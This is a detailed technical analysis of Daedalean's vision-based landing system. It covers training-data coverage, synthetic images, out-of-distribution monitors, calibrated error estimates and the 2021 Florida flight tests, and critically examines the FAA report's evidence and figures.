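The choice of parameter matters for the two systems' limits on the sun, because a limit on the sun's elevation describes the light more directly than a limit on time. An hour after sunrise at the equinox, the sun is about 15 degrees above the horizon at the equator but only about 7 degrees at latitude 60 degrees north.

For the landing system, Daedalean chose three groups of parameters. The first describes the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway. The second describes the conditions at the time, including the sun's elevation and direction, clouds, precipitation, season and whether the runway lights are on. The third describes the runway's width, length and type, the surrounding terrain and any parallel runways in view.

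These parameters describe the world outside, but the network receives only an image, so Cima and colleagues also recommend limits on the image itself. Brightness is the average intensity of the pixels, contrast is the standard deviation of their grey values, and entropy measures how much texture the image contains. The landing system's sample requirements include limits on brightness, a contrast between 25 and 95, and a sharpness above 4.5. Software can adjust a dark image to a standard brightness, but this does not restore detail that the camera did not record.

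The 4 km visibility limit has a related weakness, because Balduzzi and colleagues define visibility by what a human observer can make out. The camera in the flight tests had a fixed aperture and a maximum exposure of 5 milliseconds, so its evening images were darker than what the crew saw. FAA pilots reported that they could see a runway in the evening when the system did not detect it.

### Complete data and representative data

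A data set is complete if it covers the whole operational domain, and representative if conditions occur in it as often as they do in operation. Following EASA's 2021 guidance, Balduzzi and colleagues call representativeness the stronger requirement. But a finite data set can have either property without the other.

Suppose that one approach in twenty takes place with a low sun ahead, and that a network is wrong on 20 per cent of the images in that light and 1 per cent of all others. Its error rate in operation is 1.95 per cent. A team can collect images in both kinds of light and still measure the wrong rate if the proportions differ from those in operation. With equal numbers of each, it will measure 10.5 per cent. With one low-sun image in every 200, it will measure 1.1 per cent and underestimate the error rate by nearly half.

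A representative sample can still miss rare conditions. If a team records 500 approaches chosen at random, there is a 61 per cent chance that none of them includes a condition that occurs on one approach in a thousand.

A generalization bound assumes representative data, while a safety assessment also needs complete data, so that the average does not hide failures in rare conditions. A team can satisfy both needs by collecting extra images in rare conditions and giving each one less weight in the average. The team has to know how often each condition occurs to set the weights.

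Balduzzi and colleagues write that the joint distribution of the parameters should be derived from the concept of operations, but their concept of operations contains only ranges. It gives a maximum roll of 30 degrees, for example, but not how often the aircraft rolls by 20. Estimating such frequencies would require analysing recordings of ordinary landings. The FAA project did not do this, and its report leaves the estimate to a production-level analysis.

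A mismatch between training data and flight conditions had a small effect on the landing network. Aircraft usually approach a runway with level wings, but Daedalean rotated the training images at random so that the network would also learn banked views. This improved the coverage of roll but misrepresented how often it occurs. Balduzzi and colleagues attribute a slight systematic error in the vertical position of the vanishing point on level approaches to this mismatch.

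### What the coverage analysis found

Daedalean used more than 200,000 labelled camera images from 14 airports in Europe and the United States. About 20,000 of them came from three two-hour flights in Florida, which included just over 40 approaches, 25 of them to the same runway. If the other flights produced a similar number of images per approach, the whole collection represents roughly 400 approaches. The coverage analysis used the training and validation images, because Daedalean did not collect a test set for the project.

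Balduzzi and colleagues plotted most of the parameters in pairs and looked for empty regions.

| Parameters | Gap in the data | Daedalean's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Glide slope and sideways deviation | Steep approaches far from the centreline | Dangerous to fly |
| Camera angle and distance | Large angles close to the runway | Dangerous to fly |
| Sun elevation and direction | Sun more than 70° above the horizon | Little concern, since higher sun affects the camera in the same way |
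| Weather and season | Too little bad weather | Collect more |
| Runway width and length | Runways wider than 50 m | Must be filled |
| Terrain | Desert | Must be filled |

Most images clustered around small sideways deviations and glide slopes of 3.5 to 4.5 degrees. Balduzzi and colleagues welcomed this because operational flights should cluster similarly, although they had no measured distribution to compare with.

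Plots of two conditions at a time can also hide gaps in the data. For example, three conditions with two values each, such as near or far, dry or wet, and low or high sun, have eight combinations, but four of these can fill every plot. The training data could then include no images of a near, wet runway under a low sun, even though no plot has an empty region.

The coverage ratio avoids this problem by counting combinations of all the chosen parameters. The developers divide each of m continuous parameters into n equal intervals. Together with p discrete parameters, which have |D₁| to |Dₚ| possible values, this divides the operational domain into cells:

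number of cells = n^m × |D₁| × … × |Dₚ|

The coverage ratio is the share of cells that contain at least one image. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated it for the position parameters with n from 1 to 10. At n = 10 there were 1,000 cells, which implies three parameters, presumably distance, glide slope and sideways deviation. About 700 of the cells contained images, giving a coverage ratio of 70 per cent.

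This figure depends heavily on which parameters are included and how many intervals each is divided into. With n = 1 there is only one cell, so a single image gives a ratio of 100 per cent. With all six parameters of position and orientation and n = 10, there would be a million cells, and 200,000 images could fill at most a fifth of them. Adding the sun's elevation and direction would lower that maximum to 0.2 per cent. A cell also counts as full whether it holds one image or a thousand, so a single moment of a single flight can fill it. To make the ratio meaningful, developers would have to justify the width of the intervals, for example by showing that the network's error changes little within a cell.

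Balduzzi and colleagues say that the 300 or so cells are empty because flying there is dangerous. That is a good reason not to send a pilot to collect images, but these cells lie within the stated limits, where the system is supposed to work. A pilot who has drifted to one side on a steep approach may also need correct guidance more than most. Daedalean would have to fill the cells by other means or narrow the limits. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude in the FAA report that the data are not complete enough, as they expected for a project of moderate scope.

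### Synthetic images

Generated images can fill the cells for dangerous or rare conditions. Daedalean built three-dimensional scenes from flight surveys, or from elevation data combined with aerial photographs, and rendered about 30,000 runway images from them. The operator sets the camera position, sun and weather, and the rendering program produces an image with an exact label. A trained annotator needs about 20 seconds to label each real image, or about 1,100 hours for 200,000. Further processing can add sensor noise and lens distortion to the generated images to match the real camera.

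Daedalean also altered existing images by cropping, rotating and mirroring them and by changing their brightness, contrast and colour. It also warped the runway to show it from a slightly different viewpoint. Training used about 100 million altered samples. These alterations increase variety within the conditions the cameras recorded, but they do not add a new airfield or a real snowstorm.

Synthetic images can differ from camera images in ways that people do not notice. A network could learn to rely on the smooth grass or regular shadows produced by the rendering program, and then perform worse on a real runway. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore kept the synthetic validation images in a separate set and left synthetic data out of the coverage analysis.

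On that separate set, the network's median error in the threshold distance was 0.8 pixels, compared with 1.6 on held-out camera images. This shows that the network learned to interpret synthetic images, which were part of its training, but not that training on them improved its performance on real ones. To show that, Daedalean would have had to train one network with synthetic images and one without, then compare the two on unfamiliar real runways. The FAA report contains no such comparison. Until a developer has made one, a cell that contains only synthetic images should count as weaker evidence than a cell with camera images.

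### Conditions that nobody listed

Suppose a team lists distance, angle, sun, weather, season and terrain as its parameters and records data for every combination of their intervals, but makes all its recording flights with a clean lens. In service, insects and dirt will collect on the lens. A second team makes the same flights, half of them with a dirty lens. Both teams calculate a coverage ratio of 100 per cent, because the state of the lens is not a listed parameter. Dividing the listed parameters into narrower intervals would not reveal the difference either.

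Cima and colleagues make the general point using a projection π, which reduces each image to a few numbers. If the images in a data set D follow the operational distribution, then the numbers π(D) follow the distribution that π produces from operational images. A mismatch in the numbers is therefore evidence of a mismatch in the images. Matching numbers do not establish that the images match, because the images may differ in something that π discards.

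EASA and Daedalean call an incomplete specification of the operational space one of the most common pitfalls in real applications of machine learning. Their example, which they describe as folklore, is a tank detector that had learned to recognize the time of day instead of tanks, because the photographs with tanks and those without were taken at different hours. Checking the data by time of day would have exposed the problem, but only if someone had thought to treat it as a parameter.

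In another example, from Daedalean's own work, a network for detecting aircraft reported a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included R66 helicopters, whose rotor sits on a part with a similar triangular shape. In the FAA flight tests, the landing system briefly tracked a river with two bridges, which resembled a runway with its two ends. A requirements engineer would probably not have listed either object in advance.

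Developers can also look for such conditions by having a separate team collect the test images, by studying the images on which the network does badly, or by using saliency methods, which indicate the parts of an image that affect the output. These methods may reveal an omission, but none can show that the list is complete.

### Detecting unfamiliar images in flight

An out-of-distribution detector cannot simply compare each new image with the old ones. Each of the traffic system's tiles consists of 786,432 numbers, and many statistical tests work badly with so many dimensions. The images a camera could take over Switzerland, for example, fill only a tiny and irregular part of the space of all possible tiles.

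Cima and colleagues therefore propose reducing each image to fewer numbers and testing those. The simplest choice is to use the listed parameters and the image measures, such as brightness and contrast. For the traffic system, they suggest taking these measures separately in different parts of the image, because a distant aircraft occupies only a small part of it.

Another option is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild it. If the rebuilt image is poor, the original probably differs from the training images. An autoencoder can pick up features that nobody listed, but the compressed numbers have no obvious meaning, so it is hard to tell which values are normal. Several networks that perform the same task can also be used to detect unfamiliar images, since they are likely to disagree more on them. All these methods give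 only statistical evidence, and each will reject some good images and accept some bad ones.

The first of two kinds of check in the landing system's design uses conventional software to test whether the aircraft is inside the permitted volume and whether the image measures are within their limits. The software gets the aircraft's rough position from another system, such as satellite navigation. The FAA project aimed partly to find out whether the landing system could serve as a backup when satellite navigation fails, in which case the position check would need another source.

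The second check uses the four models in the runway extractor. For each image, Balduzzi and colleagues combine the uncertainty that the models report with the disagreement between their answers. The result is a six-by-six matrix V, which contains the variances of the six outputs and their covariances. They then compute

score = ‖ V_ij / (s_i · s_j) ‖

where s_i² is the average variance of output i over the training images. Dividing by s_i and s_j puts pixels and angles on a common scale, and the norm ‖·‖ turns the matrix into a single number. If the score is above a threshold, the system rejects the image.

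### How well the landing system's detector worked

Balduzzi and colleagues tested the second check on validation images of runways and on false detections, which are image crops that the runway detector had wrongly selected in flight. The table gives their results for three thresholds, each relative to the score that 99 per cent of the training images stayed below. Recall is the share of runway images that the check accepts, and precision is the share of accepted images that show a runway. These definitions treat an accepted image as the positive case. The FAA report's wording does the reverse, but its figures only make sense this way, since recall rises with the threshold. The last two columns can be calculated from the other figures.

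| Relative threshold | Recall | Precision | Runway images rejected | False detections accepted per 1,000 runway images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.953 | 0.991 | 4.7% | 9 |
| 0.66 (chosen) | 0.964 | 0.986 | 3.6% | 14 |
| 1.06 | 0.991 | 0.876 | 0.9% | 140 |

At the highest threshold, the check accepted 140 false detections per 1,000 runway images, so the collection must have contained at least that many. At the chosen threshold it accepted 14, so it rejected at least 90 per cent of the false detections. It also rejected 3.6 per cent of the runways.

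The runways that it wrongly rejected, its false negatives, were very distant, very close or hard to see. A distant runway is difficult to measure even for a network trained on thousands of them, so the network's reported uncertainty is high. So the score partly reflects how difficult an image is rather than how unfamiliar it is. Balduzzi and colleagues mention an alternative score that uses only the disagreement between the models, which would reduce this effect.

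The chosen threshold gave the highest product of precision and recall. This criterion treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious, but in the advisory use, the safety assessment classes loss of guidance as a minor failure condition and wrong guidance without a warning as a major one. A threshold derived from the safety assessment would probably be stricter and would reject more valid images.

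The choice of test images is the more serious limitation. Balduzzi and colleagues say a test should include three kinds of unfamiliar input: approaches in environments outside the operating limits, images with defects, and crops without a runway. They published results only for the last. Those results show that the check can distinguish a runway from something else, but not that it can recognize a runway in fog or in a desert.

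On runways that Daedalean had excluded from training, an intermediate version of the network was overconfident in four of its six outputs. For the three worst outputs, only 22 to 27 per cent of errors fell within the standard deviation the network estimated, compared with about 68 per cent for a correct estimate. A network that underestimates its errors on an unfamiliar runway may also give that runway a score that does not stand out.

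The flight tests did not provide evidence either, because the detector was not fully implemented and Daedalean had switched it off. The system gave guidance on some approaches during and after sunset, although its limits require the sun to be at least 5 degrees above the horizon. Balduzzi and colleagues described this guidance as useful, but nothing in the system enforced the limit. A separate check on the uncertainty of the filtered position worked on two approaches with a parallel runway in view. The system failed to establish a track on the intended runway, and it withheld guidance because the high uncertainty indicated that its estimate was unreliable.

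### Newer monitors for landing networks

Romeo Valentin, who co-wrote the FAA report, has since worked on monitors that do not rely on reported uncertainty alone. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), Valentin, Katz and colleagues warn that a network can be highly confident and badly wrong on unfamiliar images. They adapted receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, a check from satellite navigation. A receiver needs four satellites to determine its position and the time, and with more than four it can test whether the signals agree.

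In the landing version, the network predicts where known points such as the runway's corners appear in the image, with an uncertainty for each coordinate. Conventional software finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit these predictions, then calculates where the corners should appear from there. Four corners give eight coordinates, and position and orientation have six degrees of freedom, which leaves two for the check. If the predicted corners do not match the runway's known shape, they will differ from the calculated ones. The software divides this difference by the reported uncertainties and rejects the prediction if the result is larger than chance would explain.

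Daedalean's runway extractor could not use this check. It outputs exactly six numbers, which always correspond to some position and orientation, so there is no mismatch to measure. Its designers gave up that redundancy when they chose not to use corners. The check can also miss errors. If the network places all four corners on a parallel runway of the same size, they fit perfectly. And because the software divides the mismatch by the uncertainties the network reports, a real fault can go undetected if those uncertainties are too large.

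*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* describes a monitor for the network's internal calculations. EASA's guidance calls for monitoring a model's inputs, its outputs and its internal representation of the situation, and the last of these has received the least attention. The network divides an image into 256 patches and represents each by 384 numbers. An algorithm breaks these numbers into combinations of 512 recurring patterns.

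The researchers then compared four groups of images, from two simulators and two sources of satellite pictures. They classed a pattern as content if it occurred in the same way in all four groups, and as style if it did not. Content patterns tend to follow runway edges and markings, while style patterns follow features such as colour and haze. The monitor checks whether the network has found enough of the patterns it needs, and discards the prediction if it has not. An image can fail this check even if it is within the operating limits and several models agree on it.

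Using 34 of the 512 patterns, the monitor achieved an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that it would rank a randomly chosen pair of one suitable and one unsuitable image correctly 96 per cent of the time. This is promising for such a simple monitor, but the researchers constructed the test set artificially, using images from simulators and satellites instead of an aircraft's camera. AUROC also does not fix a threshold, so it does not measure how often the monitor would interrupt a good approach or miss a bad one.

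### Why the detector itself needs assurance

Developers might hope to approve the network with less evidence if a monitor could reliably catch every failure. ASTM F3269-17, a standard for unmanned aircraft, describes such an arrangement, in which a trusted monitor checks a complex function and switches to a simple backup when necessary. Cima and colleagues discuss a taxiing system of this type, in which a neural network finds the centreline. A monitor stops the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show that it has strayed, if a conventional vision program gives a different result, or if an autoencoder flags the image as unfamiliar, though the designers did not trust the autoencoder to enforce safety.

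Cima and colleagues argue that this arrangement cannot generally replace assurance of the network. A taxiing aircraft can brake, but an aircraft in flight has no equally simple safe state. Recognizing a dangerous situation, such as another aircraft on the runway, may be as hard as the original task, and switching to the backup can introduce new failures. Even a perfect monitor would only detect the network's failures, without making the network work often enough to be useful.

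These objections are strongest against monitors that have to understand the scene. The check on runway corners is a short geometric calculation, which engineers can develop as conventional software. But both this check and the landing system's own detector depend on the network for their inputs. The detector's four models share the same design and training data, and differ only in their random starting weights. If all four learned the same mistake, they may agree on a wrong answer. Balduzzi and colleagues accept that a full assessment would have to examine and justify the differences in how the models fail.

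Cima and colleagues conclude that the network, the tracking software and the out-of-distribution detector should together receive a high assurance level, and that the detector is subject to a statistical analysis similar to the network's. This works well for familiar images, because a team can estimate how often the detector wrongly rejects them by testing it on a random sample from the operational domain, and can put a bound on the result. Unfamiliar images have no distribution to sample from, because they include everything the developers did not foresee. A team can measure the detector's miss rate for fog, dirty lenses or rivers with two bridges only once someone has thought to include them.

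## Measured errors of the landing network, on recorded images and in flight

Daedalean measured the landing system's accuracy by comparing the network's output with labels on images kept out of training, and by flying the system in Florida. Balduzzi and colleagues published both sets of results. On the recorded images, the network usually located runways in its training data to within a pixel or two, but it did much worse on runways absent from that data. The flights revealed several kinds of failure, but there were too few flights to estimate how often each kind occurs.

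### Validation images in place of a test set

Daedalean trained the runway extractor on about 85 per cent of its real and synthetic images. It formed six validation sets of about 2,000 images each from the rest, and these differ in how similar they are to the training data. One is a random selection of camera images, many taken a fraction of a second before or after a training image, and another is a random selection of synthetic images. Three sets contain whole approaches that Daedalean left out of training, at Buochs in Switzerland, Brno in the Czech Republic and Valkaria in Florida. The training data included other approaches to these runways. The last set contains approaches to runways that were absent from training.

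Six such sets make 12,000 images, but 15 per cent of the collection would be about 35,000. Balduzzi and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The researchers used the validation images in place of the missing test set and considered the result a reasonable estimate of performance on new data. The estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because developers also use validation images to choose between networks.

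Four training experiments on the runway detector, not the extractor, illustrate how that choice works. The learning rate in the table sets how far each training step changes the weights.

| Experiment | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline network | Training loss fell but validation loss rose, so the network was memorizing its images |
| 2 | Simpler network, more altered images | Both losses fell, but they ended higher than before and far apart |
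| 3 | Learning rate varied during training | The gap was small, but the loss missed its target and later rose on the validation set |
| 4 | More altered images, lower learning rate | The two losses were nearly equal and met the target |

The developers stopped when further variants of the fourth configuration brought no improvement. Their experiments show that they could recognize and correct overfitting. Balduzzi and colleagues published loss curves but no measured detection rate, so readers cannot tell from these experiments how often the detector misses a runway.

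### Errors in runway geometry

They did publish errors for the extractor, from an intermediate version of the network after 275 rounds of training. Training usually ran for up to 1,000 rounds. The table gives errors for four of the six outputs. Each cell gives the median error, then the 95th percentile, which 5 per cent of the errors exceed. The left-right angle is the angle between the runway's two edges in the image.

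| Validation set | Vanishing point, horizontal (px) | Vanishing point, vertical (px) | Threshold distance (px) | Left-right angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random camera images | 0.6 / 6.4 | 1.6 / 16.8 | 1.6 / 18.3 | 0.4° / 1.8° |
| Synthetic images | 0.5 / 4.3 | 0.5 / 4.8 | 0.8 / 7.1 | 0.1° / 1.0° |
| Buochs approaches | 0.5 / 23.0 | 1.0 / 15.9 | 1.1 / 31.9 | 0.5° / 2.0° |
| Valkaria approaches | 1.0 / 11.5 | 1.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 12.9 | 0.4° / 1.1° |
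| Brno approaches | 0.6 / 5.5 | 6.2 / 52.8 | 5.8 / 51.6 | 0.9° / 1.9° |
| Excluded runways | 2.9 / 130.2 | 16.8 / 292.4 | 17.3 / 312.5 | 1.7° / 6.6° |

The median error in the threshold distance was eleven times as large on the excluded runways as on the random camera images. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network memorized some aspects of its training runways and needs more runways, a simpler design or stronger image alterations. The larger errors in the left-right angle worried them most, because the computed position is fairly sensitive to that angle.

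They also conclude that the network generalizes well to new images of runways in its training data. The median errors for Buochs and Valkaria support this, but those for Brno do not. The training data included other approaches to Brno, yet the network's median vertical error there was about four times that on the random images.

The vertical and threshold errors are close to each other in almost every row, probably because both come from the same mistake. The network measures the threshold distance from the vanishing point, so if it places the vanishing point 6 pixels too high but the threshold correctly, the distance will also be about 6 pixels too long. At Brno and on the excluded runways, the network seems to have located the vanishing point less accurately than the threshold itself.

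One image in twenty has a larger error than the 95th percentile, which Balduzzi and colleagues label "worst case". At six images a second, that is one such image every three or four seconds on average.

The published account of the extractor gives none of the target values that the W-shaped process requires, so nobody outside the project can tell whether a median of 1.6 pixels is good enough. It is also unclear whether these are pixels of the original camera image or of the 128-pixel crop that the network receives. If the detector's box is 200 pixels wide, the crop is 600 camera pixels wide, so each crop pixel is almost five camera pixels wide.

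### The worst images

The developers also looked at the images with the largest average errors, taken from the training and validation sets together, and found three causes.

- In images from very far away, the runway is small and blurred and its edges are almost parallel. A small error in the angle between them then moves the vanishing point a long way.
- In some images the label was wrong and the network was right.
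- In images from very close to the runway, the view changes quickly from one image to the next, and the training data contained few examples. These images lie inside the minimum distance of 0.3 nautical miles, where the system is not meant to give guidance.

Therefore, only the long-distance errors are a limitation within the operating conditions. Balduzzi and colleagues infer that they understand the worst errors and that the network has no unexpected bias. But they give examples without counting how many images belong to each group. A search for the largest individual errors can also miss a moderate error that recurs on every image of one runway, and they found such a runway when they calculated their performance guarantees.

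### How the network estimates its own errors

Each of the extractor's four models returns 27 numbers for an image. Six are the estimates of the runway geometry. The other 21 encode a covariance matrix, which gives the expected size of each error and how the errors vary together. Nobody labels the training images with these uncertainties. The models learn them through the loss, which for a single output with reported standard deviation s is, apart from a constant:

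loss = ln(s) + (estimate − true value)² / (2s²)

If the estimate is 2 pixels off, an s of 2 gives a loss of 1.2. An s of 0.5 gives a loss of 7.3, because the second term penalizes overconfidence, and an s of 10 gives a loss of 2.3, because the first term penalizes excess caution. The model has no access to its error on a particular image, so it minimizes its average loss by reporting the typical error for images of that kind, such as those of distant runways.

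This covers the difficulty of the image, which engineers call aleatoric uncertainty. It leaves out epistemic uncertainty, the possibility that the model itself is wrong because it lacked suitable training data. To estimate that, the software compares the four models:

total variance = average of the four reported variances + variance of the four estimates

If four models estimate 10, 11, 12 and 13 pixels, each with a predicted standard deviation of 1 pixel, the combined estimate is 11.5 pixels. The total variance is the average of the predicted variances, 1, plus the variance of the four estimates, 1.25. That gives 2.25, or a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels.

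### Comparing the errors with a normal distribution

Balduzzi and colleagues checked these uncertainties by dividing each error by its reported standard deviation to get a normalized error. If the reported values are right and the errors are normally distributed, the normalized errors will have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and about 68 per cent of them will lie between −1 and 1. If their standard deviation is below 1, the network overestimates its errors.

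The normalized errors were roughly normally distributed in the training and validation data, both for single models and for the four combined. A single model's errors matched the theoretical distribution well on the validation images, but combining the models added more uncertainty than the errors justified. This surprised the developers, who had expected four models with the same design and training data to give predictions that were too similar. They suggest that the models may be unstable, and propose using more of them or rescaling the uncertainties afterwards.

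Overstating uncertainty is safer than understating it, although it makes the system reject usable images. But a network that overstates its uncertainty on average can still understate it on particular runways. For the intermediate network, between 73 and 88 per cent of errors on the random camera images were within one reported standard deviation. At Brno, the figure was only 23 per cent for the vertical position of the vanishing point, about as low as on the excluded runways. If those errors were normal and centred on zero, the true standard deviation would be about 3.4 times the reported one. The filter that follows the network weights each measurement according to its reported uncertainty, so it would give the Brno measurements far too much weight.

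### From observed errors to guarantees

Balduzzi and colleagues then used the normalized errors to calculate guarantees for new images. The column headings in their table list pixels and degrees, but the figures are normalized and have no unit. The ranges below hold under the calculation's assumptions.

| Output | Observed mean | Guaranteed range of mean | Observed standard deviation | Guaranteed range of standard deviation |
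|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing point, horizontal | 0.284 | 0.255 to 0.313 | 0.570 | 0.370 to 0.739 |
| Vanishing point, vertical | 0.088 | 0.059 to 0.117 | 0.710 | 0.554 to 0.845 |
| Inclination angle | 0.073 | 0.044 to 0.102 | 0.582 | 0.375 to 0.740 |
| Left-right angle | 0.024 | −0.005 to 0.053 | 0.646 | 0.464 to 0.789 |
| Bisector angle | −0.001 | −0.030 to 0.028 | 0.506 | 0.230 to 0.678 |
| Threshold distance | −0.110 | −0.139 to −0.082 | 0.731 | 0.581 to 0.863 |

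The calculation in the last row uses the fact that the average of independent normal errors is also normal. With the assumed million test images and a standard deviation σ of at most 5 for single errors, the average has a standard deviation of at most 5/1,000, or 0.005. The total failure chance of one in 10 million, split equally among the twelve ranges, is one in 120 million for each, which corresponds to 5.76 standard deviations. The true mean is therefore within 5.76 × 0.005 = 0.029 of the observed −0.110, which gives the range from −0.139 to −0.082.

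The range for the standard deviation comes from the chi-squared distribution, which describes sums of squared normal variables. The range's upper end is 0.863, or 18 per cent above the observed 0.731. Both ranges are wider than necessary because they are based on a σ of 5, almost seven times the observed value. The developers could reduce the margin for the mean from 0.029 to 0.005, without collecting more images, by using the upper bound of 0.863 for σ instead.

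The confidence of 99.99999 per cent was calculated for a million test images that did not exist. Balduzzi and colleagues assumed, "optimistically" in their own word, that a future test set of that size would give the same averages as the validation images. With 12,000 images, the margin for the mean would rise from 0.029 to 0.26, which is larger than almost all the observed means.

The developers found that errors within an approach remain correlated for about three seconds, or 18 images. A million images would therefore carry roughly as much information as 56,000 independent ones, which increases the margin to 0.12. This correction is too small because the calculation subtracts the average error of each approach before measuring the correlation, which removes any error that stays the same all the way to the runway.

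The developers also left one runway out of the table because the network's errors there were clearly biased. They attribute the bias to a lack of training data, and explain that including the runway would have skewed their later simulation of the whole system by shifting the predicted glide slope. Leaving it out may be a sensible way to illustrate a method, but once a team removes a runway because the results are bad, the remaining images are no longer a random sample of runways. Any guarantee based on the figures then covers only runways on which the network does not have this problem, and a pilot has no way of knowing which ones those are.

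Normalized errors also don't show how large the actual errors are. A network that is usually 50 pixels off and reports an uncertainty of 50 pixels would score well in this table. Valentin and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster who predicts the same chance of rain every day, which can be right on average over the year but is of little use. They therefore also measure sharpness, the statistical term for how small the reported uncertainties are.

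A mean and a standard deviation also don't establish how often very large errors occur unless the errors are assumed to be normally distributed. At the unfavourable ends of both ranges, an exactly normal threshold error would exceed three reported standard deviations on about one image in 1,700. The real errors depart from the normal distribution mainly in that region, so the true frequency could be quite different.

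### The test flights in Florida

The flight tests took place on 31 March 2021, before Daedalean had finished the version that the FAA report describes. An experimental Cessna 182 carried the camera under its right wing. A pilot from the avionics company Avidyne flew it, and two FAA employees watched the output on a tablet in the cabin. The observers had to judge whether the drawn outline matched the runway, how far away the system found it, and whether the guidance was reasonable.

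The flights used a weaker onboard computer than the one planned for the final system, and out-of-distribution detection was switched off. The system also used satellite navigation to help select the runway before each landing, so the flights did not fully test it as a backup for when satellite navigation fails.

| Runway | Size | Approaches in training data | Test approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 975 × 23 m | 25 | 4 |
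| Sebastian 23 | 1,226 × 23 m | 2 | 7 |
| Vero Beach 12L | 1,068 × 23 m | None | 4 |
| Vero Beach 12R | 2,229 × 32 m | None | 3 |
| Melbourne 9L | 1,829 × 46 m | 4 | 2 final landings |

The first flight left Melbourne at 12:37 local time in clear weather with scattered clouds. On the first approach, to Sebastian 10, the system began giving guidance 1.9 nautical miles from the runway and stayed within 0.3 degrees of the satellite measurements for most of the descent. The developers assumed that those measurements were accurate to 10 metres. They measured the glide-slope deviation from a point 1,000 metres beyond the threshold, so for an aircraft 0.3 nautical miles before the threshold, a 10-metre error corresponds to almost 0.4 degrees. The satellite measurements were therefore too imprecise to confirm agreement within 0.3 degrees that close to the runway.

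On the second and fourth approaches, the pilot turned sharply to test the system, which lost the runway for a few seconds each time. The computer could run the detector only once every 1.4 seconds, and in between the software had to estimate where the runway had moved in the image. Daedalean gave a more flattering account in Future Transport News' *Land Safely! Daedalean’s Visual Landing System* (2021), where it described such manoeuvres as attempts to make the system lose the runway and concluded: "VLS won." (VLS stands for visual landing system.)

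The second flight took off at 18:06, and its first approaches faced severe glare from the low sun. The system performed well on all three approaches to Vero Beach 12R, although the network had not been trained on that runway. On the first of these three approaches, it slightly underestimated the distance and altitude because the runway width in the database was wrong. If the database width is 5 per cent too small, both estimates are also 5 per cent too small, but the angles remain correct. In the safety assessment, Balduzzi and colleagues treated this as wrong guidance without a warning.

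As the light faded, the system found the runway later. It engaged at 1.4 nautical miles on the first approach to runway 23 at Sebastian and at shorter distances on later ones, but always above 1 nautical mile. At 90 knots, engaging at 1 nautical mile leaves the pilot 28 seconds of guidance before the lower limit of 0.3 nautical miles. On the final landing at Melbourne, in light well outside the stated limits, the detector did not find the runway and the system did not engage.

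In a press release published by AVweb as *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* (2022), Daedalean's chief executive, Luuk van Dijk, said the system had spotted an unfamiliar runway from almost 5 kilometres away. This is consistent with the shorter distances in the FAA report, because the detector can draw a box around a runway well before the system starts to give guidance.

### Eighteen approaches or twenty

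The summary gives a total of eighteen approaches, while the appendix has plots of twenty because it includes the two final landings at Melbourne. According to the main text, the first flight had four approaches at Sebastian, four at Vero Beach and one final landing, nine in total. The second had three at Vero Beach, seven at Sebastian and one final landing, eleven in total. The appendix lists eleven under the first flight and nine under the second, so the labels of the two flights were probably swapped.

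The mix-up matters because of the sixth and eighth approaches of the nine-approach flight, the two with a parallel runway in view. According to the main text, the system withheld guidance on both. In the captions of the corresponding plots, Balduzzi and colleagues write that the system tracked something outside the runway and "provided an erroneous guidance", and that the current version, which has out-of-distribution detection, easily recognizes the situation. If the main text is right, these were losses of guidance, a minor failure condition, but if the captions are right, the pilot got wrong guidance without a warning, which is a major one.

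Even with the labels swapped, the captions and the text do not match completely, because some captions also give different runways. The captions record problems on eight of the twenty approaches.

| Problem | Approaches, as numbered in the appendix | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Runway lost for a few seconds | Flight 1: 4. Flight 2: 2 and 4 | Sharp turns and a slow computer |
| Wrong height and distance | Flight 1: 8 and 10 | Wrong runway size in the database |
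| No track on the intended runway | Flight 1: 9 | Several runways in view |
| Track outside the runway | Flight 2: 6 and 8 | No out-of-distribution detection |

The landing in near-darkness, for which the caption mentions no problem, makes nine.

### What so few approaches can establish

If all eighteen approaches had succeeded and had been independent, Daedalean could have concluded with 95 per cent confidence only that the system fails on fewer than about 15 per cent of approaches. The probability of eighteen successes, (1 − p)^18, falls to 5 per cent when the failure rate p is 15.3 per cent. Daedalean would need about 300,000 approaches without a failure to show with the same confidence that the system fails on fewer than one in 100,000.

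If the two approaches with a parallel runway count as failures and the others as successes, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 31 per cent.

The approaches were also far from independent. One aircraft flew them all on one day with one camera, to four runways at two airports. Seven approaches were to runways that the network had not seen in training, but there were only two such runways, side by side at Vero Beach. The flights therefore provide very little evidence of how the network performs at unfamiliar airports, where its results on recorded images were most concerning.

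Flight tests are much better at finding failures than at measuring how rare they are, because one case is enough to prove that a failure can happen. In about three hours of flying, the developers learned that sharp turns could overload the computer, that a wrong runway width in the database would shift the estimated altitude, and that a parallel runway could mislead the tracker. Balduzzi and colleagues included the first two in their analysis of what could make the system fail. They concluded that the system performed well and that they understood its failures, which is a fair description of a prototype but not an estimate of reliability. They did not calculate an average error for the flights, so readers cannot compare it with the errors on recorded images.

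### Newer runway networks and the traffic system

The closest recent comparison is the work of Valentin and colleagues, who trained and tested their network on LARD, a public collection of mostly synthetic runway images. Like Daedalean's extractor, their network learns to estimate its own uncertainty by minimizing a loss based on the normal distribution. Its uncertainties for the runway's corner coordinates omit the correlations included in Daedalean's covariance matrix.

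They report sub-pixel precision and well-calibrated uncertainties. Their calibration test is stricter than counting the errors within one standard deviation, because the share of true values below the predicted limit has to match the predicted probability at every level, not just at 68 per cent. Their precision can't be compared directly with Daedalean's median errors in the horizontal position of the vanishing point, although these look similar at 0.5 to 1 pixel on runways its network had trained on. An error in a corner is different from an error in a vanishing point, which may lie outside the image, and a pixel covers a different angle in each system. A proper comparison would test both networks on the same runways, preferably ones that neither had seen, and convert the errors to degrees or metres.

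Valentin and colleagues warned that a network can be overconfident on images to which it does not generalize well. Daedalean's results at Brno and on the excluded runways support this warning.

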